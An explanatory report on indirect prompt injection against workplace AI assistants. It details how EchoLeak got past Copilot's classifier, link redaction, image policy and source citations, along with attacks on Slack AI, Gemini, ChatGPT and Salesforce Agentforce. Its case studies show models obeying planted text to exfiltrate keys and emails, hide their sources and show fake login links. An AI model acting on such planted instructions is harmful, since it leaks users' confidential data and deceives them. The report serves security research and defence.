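# New attacks on workplace AI assistants, and why defences lag behind them

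## How workplace AI assistants read company data and take instructions

A workplace AI assistant uses a language model to answer questions or carry out tasks for an employee, drawing on the company's mail, files, chats and calendars. Examples include Microsoft 365 Copilot, Gemini in Google Workspace, Slack AI, and ChatGPT once a company adds connectors, which let it read from or act in other applications. The language model is a program that takes in text and continues it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It has no store of company knowledge, so the software around it looks up company material, passes it to the model, and then displays or acts on what the model writes.

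This arrangement also lets outsiders steer an assistant by writing text that it will later read. This report examines the claim that such attacks appeared within months of the assistants' deployment and that defences have lagged behind them ever since.

### One request, from question to answer

When an employee types "summarise what I need to know about project X" into Microsoft 365 Copilot, it first queries Microsoft Graph, the service through which it reaches the employee's emails, chats and documents, according to Microsoft. Microsoft calls this step grounding. It is more generally known as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds stored passages relevant to a request and gives them to the model before it answers. Copilot needs this step because a model trained on general text usually fails on questions about proprietary data, and the added passages steer its predictions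 towards the right material, as Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain in *EchoLeak*. According to a Microsoft support page, the search covers emails, files, chats, meetings, people and projects, as well as the public web and anything the employee attaches.

The assistant then combines the retrieved passages with the vendor's system instructions, the employee's request and any earlier turns of the conversation into a single block of text, called the context. The context is everything the model receives for one answer, and the model generates the answer as a continuation of it. For project X, the context might contain a page of vendor instructions, a one-line question, two planning documents, a chat thread and four emails.

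The model's output is text with formatting marks, which the application turns into headings, links and pictures. To load a picture from a web address, the employee's browser contacts the server at that address. Some output also triggers tools, such as a further search or an email. Microsoft requires the user to start or approve any action that could alter content or send it outside the company.

Different permissions apply at different points. The employee's own rights govern the search. Microsoft describes the index and the Graph queries as "security trimmed", so Copilot cannot retrieve a file that the employee cannot open. Once passages enter the context, those rights no longer apply, and a salary letter and a stranger's email appear together as text. When the answer is rendered, the employee's browser makes the requests. Tools act with the employee's credentials, or with access tokens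 that the company has granted to a connector.

The search checks whether the employee is allowed to read an item, but not who wrote it. Anyone who knows the employee's address can send them an email. The employee is allowed to read that email, so it can enter the assistant's context like any other message.

Reddy and Gujral describe a threat model (the assumptions about what an attacker can do) for EchoLeak, a flaw in Copilot that has since been fixed. The attacker has no account in the company and cannot ask Copilot questions, but can send an email or a document to someone who works there. The victim has Copilot switched on and occasionally uses it for ordinary work. Reddy and Gujral assume that the spam filter lets the email through because it contains only text and no malware. The attack also works only if Copilot's search retrieves the message, so the attacker needs some idea of what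 the employee is likely to ask about.

Microsoft points out that a successful attacker can reach only what the employee can reach. This limits the damage, but the outsider started with no access, and many employees can open far more files than they need, a problem called oversharing.

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection means placing instructions in a model's input so that it departs from what its operator or user intended. In direct injection, the attacker types the instructions to the model. In indirect injection, the attacker puts them in content that an assistant later reads for someone else, so that it follows the attacker's instructions instead of its user's. Microsoft's security staff call the direct form UPIA (user prompt injection attack) and the indirect form XPIA (cross-prompt injection attack). Microsoft gives hidden instructions in a SharePoint file as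 an example of XPIA.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of an employer that uses a model to score CVs against a job's requirements. One applicant adds a hidden line telling the system to approve the application. The employer meant the CV as material to assess, but the model may treat that line as an instruction. The line can be invisible to a human reader as long as the model processes it, according to OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks. White text on a white background will work. A plain text file with no special formatting will also work, according to *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025).

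The software developer Simon Willison coined "prompt injection" in 2022, by analogy with an attack on databases. McHugh, Šekrst and Cefalu (2025), in *Prompt Injection 2.0*, say that their company, Preamble, discovered the problem in May 2022 and reported it to OpenAI, though this is a vendor's claim to have been first. Credit for indirect prompt injection goes to Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*. Most earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person prompting the model. Greshake and colleagues saw that retrieval breaks this assumption because it "blurs the line" between data and instructions, and they demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat within months of ChatGPT's release.

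Much of what later happened to workplace assistants appears in that paper as a possibility. The delivery routes it lists include emails to "personal assistant models" and to mail programs with built-in language models. It also describes an assistant that reads an email containing instructions, gathers personal data and sends it on. Greshake and colleagues complained that companies were adding models to products faster than they were adding guardrails, and named Microsoft 365 Copilot as one of the new products.

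People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which a user persuades a model to produce something its maker forbids, such as instructions for a weapon. In indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, thinks the confusion is harmful because developers who mistake injection for jailbreaking conclude that the only risk is embarrassment to the model's vendor.

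### Why the model cannot reliably tell data from instructions

Developers try to separate instructions from data by labelling the vendor's instructions, the user's words and retrieved content differently, and by training models to give each label its proper weight. But the labels arrive in the same stream of tokens as everything else. David C says that "data" and "instructions" do not exist inside the model, which only predicts the next token.

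Experiments support him. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained small classifiers to detect, from a model's internal activations, which role (user, tool output and so on) it assigned to a piece of text. The assigned role depended more on the text's style than on its label, so retrieved content written the way users write registered largely as user text. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2 per cent where the measured confusion was lowest to 70 per cent where it was highest.

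Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, and the comparison helps up to a point. Programs use SQL to query databases. If a website pastes form input straight into an SQL command, a visitor can type a fragment of SQL and the database will execute it. A workplace assistant has the same flaw when it pastes an outsider's email into the text that steers the model, because material supplied as data can then work as an instruction.

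The comparison with SQL injection does not extend to the fix. Web developers solved SQL injection with parameterised queries, in which the program fixes the structure of the command first and supplies the visitor's input separately, so the database treats the input as a value whatever it contains. This works because SQL has a grammar that a parser can use to separate the command from the input. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that natural language has no grammar that would allow this. Model-makers also train their models to follow instructions wherever they appear. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) considers delimiters and warnings in the context useful, but not a hard security boundary. David C therefore prefers an older comparison, the confused deputy, which is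 a program with privileges that someone without them can trick it into misusing. He calls the language model an "inherently confusable" deputy.

Whether anyone could build the missing boundary into a model is a separate matter, and Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, claim a proof that current designs rule it out. Suppose an ideal detector inspects one of the model's internal representations and must guess whether it came from trusted instructions or untrusted content, each being equally likely beforehand. Its lowest achievable error rate is

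error = ½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the two kinds of representation differ: 0 if they have the same distribution, 1 if they never overlap. At a TV of 0.9 even the best detector errs 5 per cent of the time. Some overlap is certain at the model's entrance, because a word like "write" becomes the same list of numbers whoever typed it. The proof then adds two steps. Models combine information from different positions in the text through a mechanism called attention, and this mixes untrusted content into the very sums from which refusals and tool calls emerge. Training, meanwhile, covers a finite number of ways to encode a message, and an attacker has infinitely many to choose from. The conclusion is that no mechanism inside such a model can guarantee that its control decisions depend only on what untrusted text means and never on how its author encoded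 it.

This is a preprint by independent researchers that has not been peer reviewed, and it carries less weight than its title suggests. Pant and colleagues prove the overlap only for single words as they enter the model, and assume it for the deeper layers, where a model can use the surrounding text. The property they show to be unattainable is also an imperfect measure of safety, since a model that obeyed every emailed command, however encoded, would satisfy it. Nor does proving that perfect prevention is impossible show how often attacks succeed. Their list of exceptions is more useful to anyone designing an assistant. The theorem does not cover systems that process trusted and untrusted text in separate channels, or systems in which a program outside the model decides on tool calls.

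*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes separating instructions from data as an open research problem and perhaps an unattainable goal. Even perfect separation would not fully protect an assistant, because, as the paper adds, false data can mislead an agent that ignores every instruction in the data it reads. For example, if an email gives the wrong account number for a supplier, an assistant preparing a payment could copy the number even though the email contains no command.

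### The lethal trifecta

If nobody can rule out injection, the practical task is to identify which assistants attackers could turn against their users. Willison's test is whether an assistant has three capabilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. He calls this combination the lethal trifecta. An assistant with all three is vulnerable to exfiltration, in which an attacker moves data out of an organisation to a place the attacker controls. The test gives the following results for three configurations.

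| Configuration | Private data | Untrusted content | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot without company data | Only what the user types or attaches | Web pages, attachments | Links, and images if the application loads them |
| Assistant that reads only internal files | Yes | None, if employees wrote every file | The same |
| Assistant that reads outside email and renders images | Yes | Yes, from anyone with the address | Yes |

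The chatbot is the safest of the three, though its safety depends on the user. Copilot comes close to this configuration when an employee switches off Work IQ, the setting that lets it draw on work data. Work IQ is on by default for those with the add-on licence. Even with it off, an employee who attaches a confidential contract and asks Copilot to compare it with something on the web gives Copilot the confidential data it otherwise lacked.

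An assistant confined to internal files can still read text written by outsiders, because company drives are full of customer complaints saved as PDFs, CVs, invoices and tenders. The middle cell of the table is empty only if a company knows where its files came from, and few can be sure of that.

The last configuration fails the test outright. An injected instruction can make the model write an image address that points to the attacker's server and contains some of the employee's data. When the browser requests the image, it sends that data to the attacker. Security researchers call this kind of attack zero-click, because the victim only has to use the assistant as usual. If the data leaves only when the victim clicks a link in the answer, the attack is one-click. The term also covers attacks that begin with a click, such as SearchLeak, another Copilot flaw that has since been fixed. According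 to the Cloud Security Alliance, clicking a single link set off the theft of mail and files.

Removing any one of the three capabilities stops the attack. But an assistant whose job is to read mail needs the first two, which leaves only the third to remove, the ability to send data out. Willison reports that vendors have usually fixed such flaws by closing the route through which the data left.

The test covers only theft. An assistant without access to secrets can still do harm if it has tools. In Microsoft's example, an attacker tricks an assistant into sending phishing links to the user's colleagues. They see a message from someone they trust, and their mail systems detect no forgery.

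Flaws that researchers report may receive a CVE number, which identifies an entry in a public catalogue of security vulnerabilities. EchoLeak, for example, is CVE-2025-32711. Many entries also have a CVSS score, which rates severity from 0 to 10. A high score means that a flaw could do serious damage, not that anyone has used it.

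## EchoLeak: how one email made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data

Aim Security, a start-up that sells protection for AI products, disclosed EchoLeak on 11 June 2025, after Microsoft had fixed it. Goldman (2025) reports in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* that Aim's researchers spent about three months reverse-engineering Copilot and found the flaw in January 2025.

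An outsider sent an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, its search results included the email. The model followed the instructions and leaked the most sensitive item in its context by putting it in the address of an image.

Microsoft had expected attacks of this kind and had put several safeguards in place. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Ravia (2025) explains how his team at Aim got past them.

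### Four safeguards and how each failed

The email first had to pass the XPIA classifier, a filter that Microsoft trains to recognise injected instructions. Microsoft says Copilot ignores any such instructions the classifier detects in retrieved content. Aim's email got through because it read like a note to a colleague, with instructions addressed to the human recipient and no mention of Copilot, AI or assistants. Reddy and Gujral say the classifier would have flagged a cruder message that addressed Copilot by name and ordered it to ignore earlier instructions, though they inferred this without testing it.

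More training would help only so much. Office email is largely people asking each other to do things, so a classifier that treated every request as an attack would block much of the mailbox. Ravia adds that good collections of real injections are scarce, while an attacker can choose among any number of topics, tones and languages. He considers such an email very hard, though not impossible, to detect. Microsoft describes Prompt Shields, the injection classifier it uses and also offers to customers, as a probabilistic defence, meaning that it lowers the odds of an attack but doesn't catch every instance.

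The attacker could now steer the model but had no way to get data out. Copilot could not send an email on its own, so Aim turned to links.

Copilot formats its answers in a notation called Markdown. A link is usually written as the visible words followed directly by the web address. If the model puts a secret in an address on the attacker's server, the attacker can read it in the server's log as soon as someone clicks. Microsoft had foreseen this too, so Copilot deleted links to outside sites from its answers before the employee could click them, a safeguard called link redaction.

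Markdown also has a less common form of link, in which a label follows the visible words and the address appears elsewhere in the text, next to the same label. Microsoft's redaction filter did not recognise this form, but the program that displayed the answer turned it into a working link. A filter like this has to cover every link format that the display program accepts. The gap gave Aim an attack that needed only one click from the user.

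To avoid needing a click, Aim replaced the link with an image, which a browser loads automatically. Markdown's syntax for images is nearly the same as for links, so the image got through the same gap in the filter. But the browser blocked it because of Copilot's Content Security Policy (CSP). A website sends a CSP to the browser to list the domains from which a page may load images and other resources. Copilot's list for images had about thirty entries, mostly Microsoft's own domains, and did not include the attacker's server.

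A CSP controls which servers the browser contacts but not what those servers do next, so Ravia's team searched the allowed domains for a service that would fetch an outside address itself. They found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's product for shared sites and files, but it worked only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site. Then they found another in Microsoft Teams that needed no invitation. The browser requested an image from Teams, as the CSP allowed, and Teams then requested the attacker's address, which contained the secret. Making someone else's server fetch an address the attacker chooses is an old web attack called server-side request forgery (SSRF).

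Willison (2025) instead calls the Teams address an open redirect, a page that forwards the browser to whatever address the link contains. Ravia's account, in which Microsoft's server did the fetching, is more convincing because a redirect would have sent the browser itself to a domain that the CSP did not allow.

The fourth safeguard was the list of sources that Copilot normally gives with an answer, which could have led the employee to a strange email. Aim's email therefore asked its "recipient" never to refer to it, for compliance reasons, and Copilot left it off the list. Reddy and Gujral think the victim would have noticed at most what looked like a broken image.

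The attacker did not need to know what data was available, because the email had the model select it. According to Ravia, the leak could include anything in Copilot's context: the conversation so far, whatever Copilot had fetched from the employee's mail and files, and details loaded in advance, such as the names of the user and the organisation. The attack chain he describes did not reach files that Copilot had not fetched. How much an attacker gained therefore depended on what the employee was asking about. A question about a planned acquisition, for example, might expose much more than one about parental leave.

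### How the email came to be retrieved

The attack works only if Copilot's search picks the attacker's email out of a mailbox that may hold thousands of others. Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, told Goldman that Copilot scans a user's emails in the background, which would suggest that receiving the message was enough. According to Ravia's report, however, the search returns the email when the employee asks a question that resembles it, and the team designed the email to resemble many questions.

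Search systems of this kind usually measure resemblance with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a piece of text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software computes an embedding for each stored passage in advance and another for the question when it arrives. It then compares them, most often by cosine similarity:

cos(q, d) = q·d / (|q||d|)

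Here q is the embedding of the question and d that of the passage. The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom line divides by their lengths as vectors, so that only their direction counts. The score runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means the two vectors point the same way. In an invented example with two numbers per embedding, a question at (3, 4) and a passage at (4, 3) score 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96, while a passage at (4, −3) scores 0 against the same question. Real embeddings have many more numbers. The software ranks the passages by score and puts the top few into the context.

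Ravia assumes Copilot's search works this way but says he does not know. Microsoft says only that Copilot uses a "dedicated semantic database", which fits his assumption but does not confirm it.

An attacker therefore has to outrank genuine documents. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested how hard that is on 11 public collections ranging from about 26,000 to 8.8 million documents. For each of 100 ordinary queries per collection, they planted one malicious text and checked whether it ranked among the top five results. A plain injected instruction never did. Many earlier experiments skipped this step by placing the malicious text in the context from the start, or by having the user ask about the "latest email", so their success rates apply only to attacks whose text has already been retrieved.

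An attacker who knows the search system can get text retrieved more easily. When Chang and colleagues added a short string tuned to the query and the embedding model, the text reached the top five results almost every time on most of the collections. The attack failed mainly when many genuine documents closely matched the query. On the largest collection, the fifth-best genuine document had an average similarity to the query of 0.82 when the attack failed and 0.75 when it succeeded. Strings tuned for one embedding model did not always work on another, and in one pairing only 10 per cent did. Chang and colleagues suspect that an attacker needs to know, or guess well, which model the target uses to succeed, and Aim did not know which one Copilot used.

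Aim's solution was what Ravia calls RAG spraying. A short email has one embedding, and only questions with embeddings close to it will retrieve the email. An attacker who spreads the same instructions across many embeddings has a better chance of matching a question. Sending many emails would do this, but Aim sent one very long email, because search software commonly cuts long documents into passages and gives each passage its own embedding.

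Ravia first considered making the copies differ by altering their characters. He theorised that small random changes, such as a 5 in place of an s or a few stray characters at the end, would leave a text understandable to the language model but move its embedding. Aim tried this on text-embedding-ada-002, an embedding model from OpenAI, and found that the similarity between a text and its altered copy could fall as low as 0.7. That is low for this model, which rates even the phrases "Greeting card messages" and "Exploring philosophy of science" as more similar.

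The test supports only half of the theory. It shows that the embedding moves in the most favourable case Aim reports, but Ravia reports no measurement of whether a language model still follows the altered text. Moving a copy away from the original also does not bring it closer to a question an employee is likely to ask. Aim could not have placed the copies deliberately, because it did not know Copilot's embedding model.

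A simpler email worked. Each of its sections claimed to be a complete guide to an office topic, such as onboarding new employees, common HR questions or leave of absence, and repeated the attacker's instructions. Ravia reports that Copilot then retrieved the email in response to questions on various topics. He does not say how often this happened, how many questions the team tried or how full the test mailbox was.

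An invented example shows why the number of passages matters. Suppose that each passage has a 2 per cent chance of being retrieved for a random question, and that the email contains 30 of them. If the passages are independent, the chance that at least one is retrieved is

1 − 0.98^30 ≈ 0.45

or about 45 per cent, against 2 per cent for a single passage. With five unrelated questions the figure would rise to about 95 per cent.

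The passages in Aim's email were not independent. They shared a sender and a block of instructions, which makes their embeddings alike, so a question that misses one is more likely to miss the others. If all 30 always came up together or not at all, the chance would still be 2 per cent. If no two ever came up for the same question, the chances would add up to 60 per cent, and the headings on separate office topics push the email towards that higher figure. The 2 per cent is also unlikely to hold for every passage, because a company with a well-kept HR site has good documents on parental leave, and these compete for the same few places.

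Chang and colleagues' result of zero does not apply directly to EchoLeak, because their plain instruction was unrelated to the queries, while Aim's sections at least named a topic. Their test in which the malicious text began with a copy of the query is a closer comparison. That text did better than the plain instruction but much worse than the tuned strings, and on one collection it reached the top five for only about a fifth of the queries. Aim had to guess the topic without seeing the question. The published evidence therefore shows that retrieval was possible, but not how often an attacker with no inside knowledge would have succeeded in a busy mailbox.

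### LLM scope violation

Each part of Copilot was working normally when the data leaked. Copilot is meant to receive emails and retrieve documents that the employee may read. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) attributes the fault to the combination, which matches Willison's lethal trifecta.

Aim calls this an LLM scope violation. Ravia defines it as instructions from an untrusted source making the model use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. He considers it a breach of the principle of least privilege, the rule that each part of a system should have only the access it needs. Under that rule, an email from outside the company should not be able to make Copilot use the company's files.

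Copilot had permission to read everything it leaked, because the employee did, but it wrongly used that permission on a stranger's instructions. Goldman's explanation of the term, as a model exposing data beyond what it is authorised to handle, obscures this.

Ravia compares the email to a low-privilege program that uses a high-privilege one. On Unix systems, a program with the suid setting runs with the rights of its owner, often the administrator, no matter who starts it. A user with few rights can exploit a carelessly written suid program to read files they couldn't otherwise open. In EchoLeak, the email has few rights but exploits a language model that has many. David C prefers to describe prompt injection as a confused deputy problem, which is much the same idea.

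The comparison has a limit, though. An operating system records which user started a program, so a careful programmer can check that user's rights before the program opens a file. A language model has no such record, only labels that are part of the text.

Willison thinks the new term is unnecessary because he sees EchoLeak as one more consequence of that old weakness. Ravia defends the term by arguing that narrower names help engineers build narrower defences. "Buffer overflow" is the general name for a program writing past the end of the memory set aside for it. Once engineers had singled out stack overflows, which happen in one region of memory, they could build a specific check against them, called a stack canary. Ravia hopes for something similar here, and proposes treating it as a warning sign when an outside email contains instructions that refer to data beyond the email itself.

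That sign would be hard to use alone, because plenty of legitimate mail also refers to data beyond the email, such as a customer's request to "please send me the figures we discussed last week". A detector would need information about whether the employee wanted the assistant to act on the request, and the email does not contain it. Aim sells a product that it says protects against scope violations, so it has a commercial interest in the category. Willison is right that the cause is not new, but "scope violation" is still a useful term for separating injections that reach confidential data from those that only distort a summary.

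### The claim to be first

Aim calls EchoLeak the first known zero-click AI vulnerability and the first practical attack that adversaries could weaponise against a language-model application. Trade publications repeated the claim, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* calls the discovery "a world first". But Willison calls it "an extended variant" of attacks already seen in a dozen products.

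Most of EchoLeak's parts had appeared before. Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot*, an August 2024 blog post by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, reports that Bing Chat loaded images without a click in 2023, until Microsoft fixed it. The closest precedent is his November 2023 attack on Google's Bard, described in Embrace The Red's *Hacking Google Bard*. The instructions were in a Google Doc that the attacker had shared with the victim (Willison, 2023), and the data was sent out in the address of a Markdown image. Google's CSP blocked images from unknown servers but allowed Google's own domains. One of those domains hosted Apps Script, which let anybody run small programs, and Rehberger used one to receive the data. EchoLeak got past Microsoft's CSP in much the same way, using a Microsoft domain.

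Researchers had also attacked Microsoft 365 Copilot itself by email. In Rehberger's 2024 demonstration, an email made Copilot search for other emails and documents, including confirmation codes for Slack. This search went further than EchoLeak, which, as Ravia describes it, took data already in the context. The same month, Willison (2024) described a video by Michael Bargury in which Copilot leaked data after the user asked it to summarise an email containing hidden text.

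Ravia's longer answer about whether the attack was new is more careful than his headline. He accepts that earlier attacks could steal data, but says they either needed the user to point the assistant at the malicious item or tightly limited what the attacker could take. Bargury's demonstration fits the first case, since the user had to ask about the malicious email itself. Aim's email could sit in the mailbox until an ordinary question about onboarding or holidays led Copilot to retrieve it. This is a real advance, but it depends entirely on that retrieval, the one part of the chain for which Aim published no success rate.

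The precedents are harder for Microsoft to explain than for Aim. Microsoft says that after Rehberger reported a leak through Markdown images, it blocked the technique with a fixed rule that does not depend on a model's judgement, and also looked for variants. Such a rule is guaranteed to work only on the cases it covers, and EchoLeak succeeded with images that used a different notation and a different server.

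Willison (2026) reports a similar flaw, since fixed, in Superhuman AI, an email assistant. Its content security policy (CSP) allowed images from docs.google.com, where Google Forms would store data placed in the URL. Malicious instructions in one email used this to send out the contents of dozens of others.

### Severity and known use

Microsoft gave EchoLeak a CVSS score of 9.3 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (high). GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the public record, shows how the two assessments differ. Both treat the attack as easy to carry out over a network, without an account or any action by the user, and both rate the loss of confidentiality as high. Microsoft adds a small loss of integrity, meaning that an attacker could alter data as well as read it. It also treats the damage as spreading beyond the component that contains the flaw,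 which raises the score more than the loss of integrity does.

Nobody has reported criminals using EchoLeak. Microsoft told Goldman that its customers were unaffected, and SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft's advisory said there had been no attacks in the wild. Aim knew of no victims. The US cybersecurity agency CISA listed exploitation as "none" three days after disclosure, and the entry had not changed more than a year later.

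Reddy and Gujral note in their timeline that EchoLeak was not exploited in the wild. Their title may suggest otherwise, since it calls EchoLeak "the first real-world zero-click prompt injection exploit", but by "real-world" they mean that the attack worked on a product in commercial use. They worked from published material and did not reproduce the attack, so their paper does not independently confirm how well it worked.

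The absence of known victims is weaker evidence than it would be for an ordinary break-in. The attack left no malware, kept the email out of Copilot's list of sources, and sent its final request through Microsoft's own service, so an employee or a company would have had little to notice. Microsoft was best placed to check, so its statement is the best evidence available, but outsiders cannot easily verify it.

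Microsoft finished the fix on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. Ravia knew of no administrator setting that could have prevented the attack before then. Office 365 IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) describes how companies can now keep Copilot from processing external email. With that restriction, Copilot cannot help with messages from customers or suppliers.

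## Other ways in: shared files, links and stored memory

Keeping external email away from Copilot closes one route, but assistants read much other content that strangers can write. Some of the remaining routes are open to a colleague with an account, some to anyone who can share a file with an employee, and some to anyone with a web browser. They also differ in how likely the assistant is to read the planted text. EchoLeak depended on a search selecting its email from a whole mailbox, whereas several later attacks exploited a request that was almost certain to bring up the planted item.

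### Chat channels

Slack AI answers an employee's questions about the company's Slack messages. It searches that employee's private channels and every public channel in the workspace, including ones the employee has never joined. *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*, published by the security company PromptArmor in August 2024, shows how anyone with an ordinary account could use this to steal information from other people's private channels.

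In the demonstration, the victim had saved an API key (a secret string that lets a program use an online service) in a private channel with no other members. The attacker opened a public channel, also with no other members, and posted a message telling the model what to do when anybody asked for that key. When the victim asked Slack AI for the key, the search fetched both messages. Slack AI answered with a false error message and a link for logging in again. The model had put the key in the link's address, so a click would send the key to the attacker, who never needed to see the private channel.

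The victim had little chance of tracing the attack, because Slack AI cited only the victim's own channel as its source and the attacker's message did not appear on the first page of search results. The missing citation seems to have been luck, since Slack AI did cite the attacker's channel in a second test. In EchoLeak, by contrast, the attacker had to include an instruction in the email telling Copilot not to mention it.

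Slack at first found the evidence insufficient, replying that the information was in a public channel, which every member can read by design. This reply overlooked that the key came from a private channel, while the public one held the attacker's instruction. After PromptArmor published, Slack (2024) announced a patch and said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. It said the flaw let someone with an existing account in the workspace phish users "under very limited and specific circumstances".

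The need for an account limits the attack to insiders and people who have stolen an insider's login. But that same month Slack AI began to draw on uploaded files and connected drives as well as messages. If an employee downloaded a PDF with hidden instructions and uploaded it to Slack, an outsider's text would reach the assistant without the outsider joining the workspace. PromptArmor thought this was very likely to work, but it had finished its tests before the change and did not try it.

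### Shared documents and invitations

Outsiders can share a Google Doc with a company's employees or send them calendar invitations without a company account. GeminiJack, which Noma Security disclosed in December 2025, used both methods against Gemini Enterprise, Google's set of assistant tools for companies. A company chooses which sources, such as Gmail, Calendar and Docs, Gemini Enterprise may search, and the assistant can then draw on them for every question.

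The planted item was a document, event or email containing hidden instructions. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*, the attack began when an employee's routine search returned that item. Gemini then searched the company's data for terms the attacker had chosen and put the results in the address of an image, which the employee's browser loaded. SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise* gives emails from the sales department as an example of what the attacker might ask for.

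GeminiJack went further than EchoLeak, which took only what was already in the context. It made the model run a new search for the attacker. The employee's question mattered only because it led the assistant to retrieve the planted item.

Accounts of the fix differ. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Google fully separated Gemini Enterprise from Vertex AI Search, a search platform with the same weakness, so that the two no longer share language-model workflows. Sasi Levi, who leads security research at Noma, told SC Media that Google had not disclosed the technical details and that Noma did not know what had changed in the architecture. Yet Noma claims in its post that the fix addresses the confusion of instructions with content. Separating the products limits how far a flaw in one can spread to the other, but it does not explain how either model now recognises a planted instruction. No current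 model does this reliably, so Noma's claim needs more evidence than the company has given.

Calendar invitations suit an attacker particularly well. When someone asks what is on this week, the assistant fetches events by date, so the invitation does not have to resemble the question or outrank other documents. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) presents 14 attack scenarios that use invitations, emails and shared documents against Google's Gemini assistants. The victims in these scenarios are private individuals and the attackers include burglars and jealous spouses, but GeminiJack used the same mail and calendar routes against companies.

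Gemini divides its work among agents that each have their own tools, with separate agents for Calendar, Gmail and devices in the home. A central model, the orchestrator, decides which agent to call. As precautions, Google had isolated each agent's context and prevented agents from starting one another. But agents have to report back to the orchestrator, and a list of the week's events includes their titles. Nassi and colleagues put their instructions in the title of a meeting. In most of the demonstrations, Gemini was instructed to do nothing until the user's next message, which might be just "thanks". By then the instructions were in the orchestrator's context, and the orchestrator could call any agent.

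The researchers used this method to open the windows of a flat, switch on its boiler, delete a calendar event, stream the user's video through Zoom and send the titles of six meetings to an outside server. They ran every test on their own accounts.

The attack works only if the invitation appears in the victim's calendar. Google lets users choose whether to show invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user replies. Nassi and colleagues assume that most people keep the default setting, which is plausible, though they give no figures. An attacker who has already exchanged emails with the victim has a better chance under the stricter settings.

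Nassi and colleagues rate ten of the 14 attacks as high risk or worse. (They give the proportion as 73 per cent, although ten out of 14 is 71.) Their method, which they adapted from a standard for car security, combines the harm an attack would do with its likelihood. For likelihood they score six factors from 0 to 3, with higher numbers for easier attacks: equipment, expertise, opportunity, knowledge of the target, preparation time and the victim's involvement. An attacker with a laptop, a computing degree and the victim's email address, who needs less than a day to prepare, can strike at any time and relies on a routine question, scores

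(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5

and anything from 2.4 upwards counts as "very likely". With the defences they recommend, they expect the attacker to need far more skill, equipment, inside knowledge and time, and the score falls to

(1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2) / 6 ≈ 1.17

which counts as "unlikely", but only just, because the band ends at 1.2. One more point on any factor would lift the attack into the next band. These scores are also estimates of how hard an attacker would find the job. Nassi and colleagues did not build the defences and attack them, so the improvement is a forecast.

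Google responded by asking users to confirm more of the sensitive actions, handling web addresses more strictly and adding classifiers that look for injected instructions. In its statement, the company called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks on Google's live products.

A third attack reached ChatGPT through a document. It was one of a series of exploits that Zenity, another security company, named AgentFlayer and says affected ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot, Copilot Studio, Gemini and Salesforce Einstein, among others, according to The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits*. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes the ChatGPT case in detail. The victim had connected ChatGPT to Google Drive and then uploaded a document for it to summarise. Tiny white text in the document contained instructions for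 ChatGPT to search the Drive for API keys instead and put them in the address of an image. OpenAI already checked image addresses before loading them, but Zenity bypassed the check. It also overcame the model's resistance to handling credentials through wording alone.

Zenity calls the attack zero-click because the victim does nothing further once the file is in ChatGPT. The victim must still choose that particular file and upload it, which is much more than EchoLeak required. But uploading puts the document straight into the context, so the attacker doesn't have to rely on a search retrieving it. The Decoder's *An invisible prompt in a Google Doc made ChatGPT access data* describes a more dangerous variant, in which someone merely shares the document and a request to summarise a recent meeting triggers the attack. That version would depend on retrieval again, and Zenity's write-up demonstrates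 only the upload. Nassi and colleagues jokingly call their attacks "1/2-click", a reasonable label because how much effort an attack demands of its victim depends on which requests count as ordinary use.

OpenAI quickly patched the flaw that Zenity had demonstrated. The Decoder adds that the flaw could leak only small amounts of data, not whole documents. Even a small leak can be serious, because an API key is only a few dozen characters long and may give access to an entire system.

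### Public web forms

An attacker can fill in a form on a company's website without knowing any employee's name. Salesforce sells customer relationship management (CRM) software, which companies use to record their customers and sales. Its Web-to-Lead feature turns each form submission into the record of a potential customer, or lead. Noma Security found that text in the form's description field could steer Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building AI agents. The Hacker News' *Salesforce Patches Critical ForcedLeak* (2025) gives the flaw's CVSS score as 9.4.

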